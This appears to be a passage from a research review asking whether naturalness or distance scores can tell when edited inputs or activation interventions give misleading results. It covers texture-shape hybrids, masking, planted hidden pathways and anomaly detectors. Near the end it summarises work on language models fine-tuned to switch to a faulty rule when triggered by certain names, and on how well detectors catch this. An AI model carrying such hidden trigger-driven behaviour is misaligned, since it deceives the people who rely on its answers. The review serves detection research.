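A new combination also need not be difficult for the model. The benchmark's creators had found that accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, but *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) found that accuracy rose with compound divergence in three groups of datasets, with average correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. It attributes this to diversity in the training data, which probably rose along with the divergence. The correlations show that compound divergence alone is a poor guide to whether a model will do well,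 but they don't show that unfamiliar combinations help.

### Texture–shape conflict images

Hybrids such as the cat with elephant skin are a hard case for any naturalness check because shape and texture agree in practically every photograph. The hybrids therefore lie outside the support of the training distribution or close to its edge, and a perfect density model should rate them badly. That rating would not show whether the test works. Research from 2025 and 2026 found several faults in the test that have little to do with how natural the pictures look.

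Style transfer does not cleanly separate shape from texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that the transferred texture also carries colour and pieces of outline. Kim and colleagues compared many classifiers' performance on the hybrids with their performance on pure shape images. Classifiers that were better at recognising a hybrid's shape also tended to do better on edge drawings, but not on silhouettes, so the hybrids mainly test local outlines. Classifiers that were better at recognising a hybrid's texture also tended to do better on the shape images, which suggests that the texture contained some shape information.

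Style transfer also doesn't control the strength of each cue. In one hybrid, elephant texture makes a keyboard unrecognisable, and in another, clock texture hides a bear. Such failed images might even get higher naturalness scores, because an image that has lost one cue no longer contains a conflict.

People had trouble with the hybrids too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify shapes and textures. The participants' agreement on the hybrids, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. In the original study by Geirhos and colleagues, participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each class. Burgert and colleagues think this may have encouraged answers based on shape.

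Other faults concern the scoring. Because the usual shape score ignores answers that match neither cue, a classifier that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Restricting the permitted labels can also attribute to the classifier an answer it did not give. If its first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list makes it appear to have recognised a cat.

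A score can also change for an unintended reason. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that training networks on stylised pictures raised their shape scores about as much as masking the background texture did for ordinary networks.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images that present shape or texture on its own. Standard ImageNet classifiers, choosing among all their labels, identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, compared with 4% and 21% in the hybrids. A ResNet-50's measured preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. Part of the higher accuracy comes from the new test's use of classes with especially distinctive shapes or textures. The test also measures which cues a classifier can use, not which one prevails when they conflict. Still,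 the classifiers recognised the isolated shapes and textures far more often than the hybrids, even though images of isolated cues are also unlike ordinary photographs.

### Inputs that are strange only to some models

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that a model can classify an out-of-distribution input correctly and an in-distribution input wrongly. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would still reject the first and accept the second. A score therefore has to take the model into account to predict whether a test result is misleading.

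Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 increasingly classified the images as "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its wrong predictions had little to do with the object, and its predictions changed even when the hidden patches were unimportant. A vision transformer, which can skip patches instead of receiving black ones, kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing.

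That comparison changes both the model and the method of removing patches. In a cleaner comparison using only ResNets, Jain and colleagues retrained the network on photographs with half the patches blacked out, and its predictions became much more stable on the same kind of masked image.

The black patches did make a test misleading for the ordinary ResNet. LIME, a method that explains an answer by hiding parts of the image, chose different regions depending on the fill colour. Across eight colours, its choices agreed barely more than random choices would. Blacking out the regions it chose also changed the network's answers about as quickly as blacking out random regions. With the vision transformer, blacking out LIME's regions changed the answers clearly faster than blacking out random ones.

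A tester can check whether a model is responding to the edit itself without using a naturalness score. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measures this problem as a shift in the overall mix of the model's predictions after features are removed. If a classifier labels 1 in 1,000 ordinary photographs "crossword puzzle" but 1 in 5 masked ones, it is probably responding to the mask.

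Hase and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on sentence pairs and film comments, using ten random seeds, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They used accuracy as a proxy for how out-of-distribution the resulting inputs were for the model. Accuracy would fall anyway as information disappeared, so they removed the same tokens in five ways and compared the results:

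- hiding the tokens from the network's attention
- replacing them with the mask token
- replacing their embeddings with zeros
- deleting them and closing the gap
- filling the gaps with a language model's suggestions and averaging the classifier's predictions

Hiding the tokens and using the mask token worked best. With BERT on film comments, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with the mask token. Filling the gaps was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it was the only method that produced text without missing words and would probably have scored best on a perplexity check. Its accuracy may have been low because the suggested words carried cues of their own, such as "dull" in a favourable comment. Accuracy can therefore fall because a replacement is misleading as well as because it is unfamiliar.

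Hase and colleagues then added to the training data a copy of every example with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. This raised accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the methods they retrained with. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The test inputs' perplexity under an outside language model would have been the same before and after this training, so perplexity could not have predicted the improvement.

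The training also changed test results. One test removes the words that an explanation marks as important and records how far the classifier's confidence drops. With explanations found by random search, the drop on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 55.8 points for ordinary classifiers and 31.6 for the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution inputs make it easier to find removals that push confidence to an extreme. But the retrained classifiers are different models and may rely on different words, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure how much of the original drop was misleading.

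The obvious remedy is to compute the score from the tested model's own activations. Li and colleagues object that such scores measure the model's representation instead of the input, but that seems like an advantage for predicting misleading results.

### Evidence from edits to internal activations

The best-controlled evidence on this question comes from researchers who edit a network's activations directly, because they can build a fault into the network and know exactly which results it makes misleading.

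In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two effects of replacing an activation. Replacing it deletes information, and the new value may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network may then process the input as if it were a different one. If the new value contradicts the other activations, the network may instead process the input in a way it never processed any training example.

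To estimate the size of each effect, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage to GPT-2 small's performance on a simple sentence-completion task. For the median component, this replacement did 17.7% as much damage as inserting the activation from another sentence. Both replacements delete all the original information, so Li and Janson attribute the rest of the damage from the inserted activation to spoofing. An activation from a real sentence is natural on its own, which is further reason to doubt that checking each part separately is enough.

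*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless from pernicious departures from natural activations. Moving an activation any distance along a direction that later layers don't use is harmless because it cannot affect the output. A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the edit.

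One example is a small network with three hidden units, which answers "A" when the units sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations. The edit adds the difference between the class averages to each B activation.

| Activation | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
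| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes both answers to A. For the first B activation, it works entirely through the third unit, which no natural input activates. For the second, it works through a unit that the network also uses for natural A inputs. Both edited activations are exactly the same distance, 0.87, from the nearest natural one, so a nearest-neighbour score could not be used to distinguish the misleading result from the sound one.

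An edit can also have an effect that appears only in another context. Grant and colleagues add a context value and a third class, C, to the example. With a context value of 0.8, the first edited activation produces C, although no natural activation would. A tester who tried only lower context values would miss this effect.

Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim being made. An edit that works through a hidden pathway can still show that a direction is enough to control the output, but not that the network normally uses that direction. Grant and colleagues offer no general method for recognising harmful departures, but they do report some evidence that distance is a useful measure. In a small artificial network, edits that stayed closer to the natural distribution transferred better to new classes, and distance explained 73% of the variation.

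### Hidden pathways in language models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance scores on four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They planted pathways that stay inactive on every benchmark prompt and respond only when an edit pushes later activations outside their normal state. An edit succeeded through the wrong mechanism if it produced the intended answer but the answer changed back when they switched the pathways off.

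In the gender task, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the other task, it chooses between "is" and "are". Some pathways are visible because individual neurons leave their normal range. The in-range pathways spread their effect over 128 neurons and keep each within its normal range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen compared distance scores with a downstream test called Hidden-Pathway Contribution. The test reruns the model while holding each later neuron within the range seen on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much the preference for that answer shrinks. For example, an edited model might favour "she" over "he" by 5 units, but by only 1 unit with the neurons held in range. If the typical margin on natural prompts is 4 units, the score is (5 − 1) / 4 = 1.

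The table gives the range of average AUROCs across models and pathway types for distinguishing wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Local PCA measures how far an activation is from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations.

| Score | Gender, visible | Gender, in-range | Is/are, visible | Is/are, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
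| Local PCA | 0.21–0.43 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.32–0.73 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Downstream test | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances were worse than guessing at identifying misleading edits for every model, because those edits tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, whereas the model's normal mechanism often needs a larger change. Keeping only the closest edits would therefore have increased the share of misleading results.

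The downstream test's high scores should be discounted somewhat, because the visible pathways produce exactly the kind of activity it checks for. The test was unreliable on the in-range pathways, which are the harder case. A version that first moves activations towards nearby natural ones scored 0.73 to 0.85 on the two Pythia models, but only 0.48 on the gender task with Qwen2.5-7B.

Planted pathways show what a score can miss, but they don't show how often real models have such pathways. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. However, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the misleading edits that used planted in-range pathways, so it can't rule out such pathways in the unmodified models. The most suspicious cases came from Qwen2.5-7B, when the search for an edit excluded the directions that normally carry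 the answer. On the is/are task, about 30% of these successful edits depended on out-of-range activity when the search excluded only a few directions. The suspicious edits were also 2.5 to 7 times further from natural activations than standard ones, so distance may be a useful warning in some settings.

### How far this carries over to edited inputs

The specific AUROCs do not carry over to edited inputs, because an internal edit can set activations to values that no input can produce, while an edited review or photograph cannot. For inputs too, though, distance measures how far an edit departs from natural data, but not whether the model's answer depends on that departure, as the experiments with shuffled features and blacked-out patches show.

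Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) provide evidence closer to ordinary editing in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. Changing the name therefore switches the mechanism, even though both kinds of prompt are natural and appeared in fine-tuning. They fitted detectors to the models' activations on easy prompts with the first kind of name, then tested whether the detectors could identify when a model was using the faulty rule on harder prompts.

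Averaged over detectors, the AUROC for addition was 0.86 with Mistral and 0.93 with Llama. For judging sentiment, it was close to chance, at 0.49 with Mistral and 0.53 with Llama. For questions about city populations, it was 0.91 with Mistral but 0.49 with Llama, though the correct answers in that dataset also differed sharply between the easy and hard questions. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

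The way a tester finds an edit may matter as much as the edit's naturalness score. Liu and Chen also trained a search method to find edits that produced the intended answer. On the gender task, with visible pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes worked mainly through those pathways. Programs that search for inputs that change a classifier's decision are likewise rewarded for using any route that works. Their results therefore deserve more suspicion than those from an edit that someone wrote without consulting the model, even if both edits get the same score.

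A tester could also adapt the downstream test to edited inputs. For an edited review, the tester would hold the later neurons within their ranges on real reviews with the same predicted label, then check whether the answer stays the same. This would probably work poorly when two ordinary cues conflict, the case this section began with. Each neuron may then stay within its normal range even though the combination is new, and the downstream test was least reliable in such cases.
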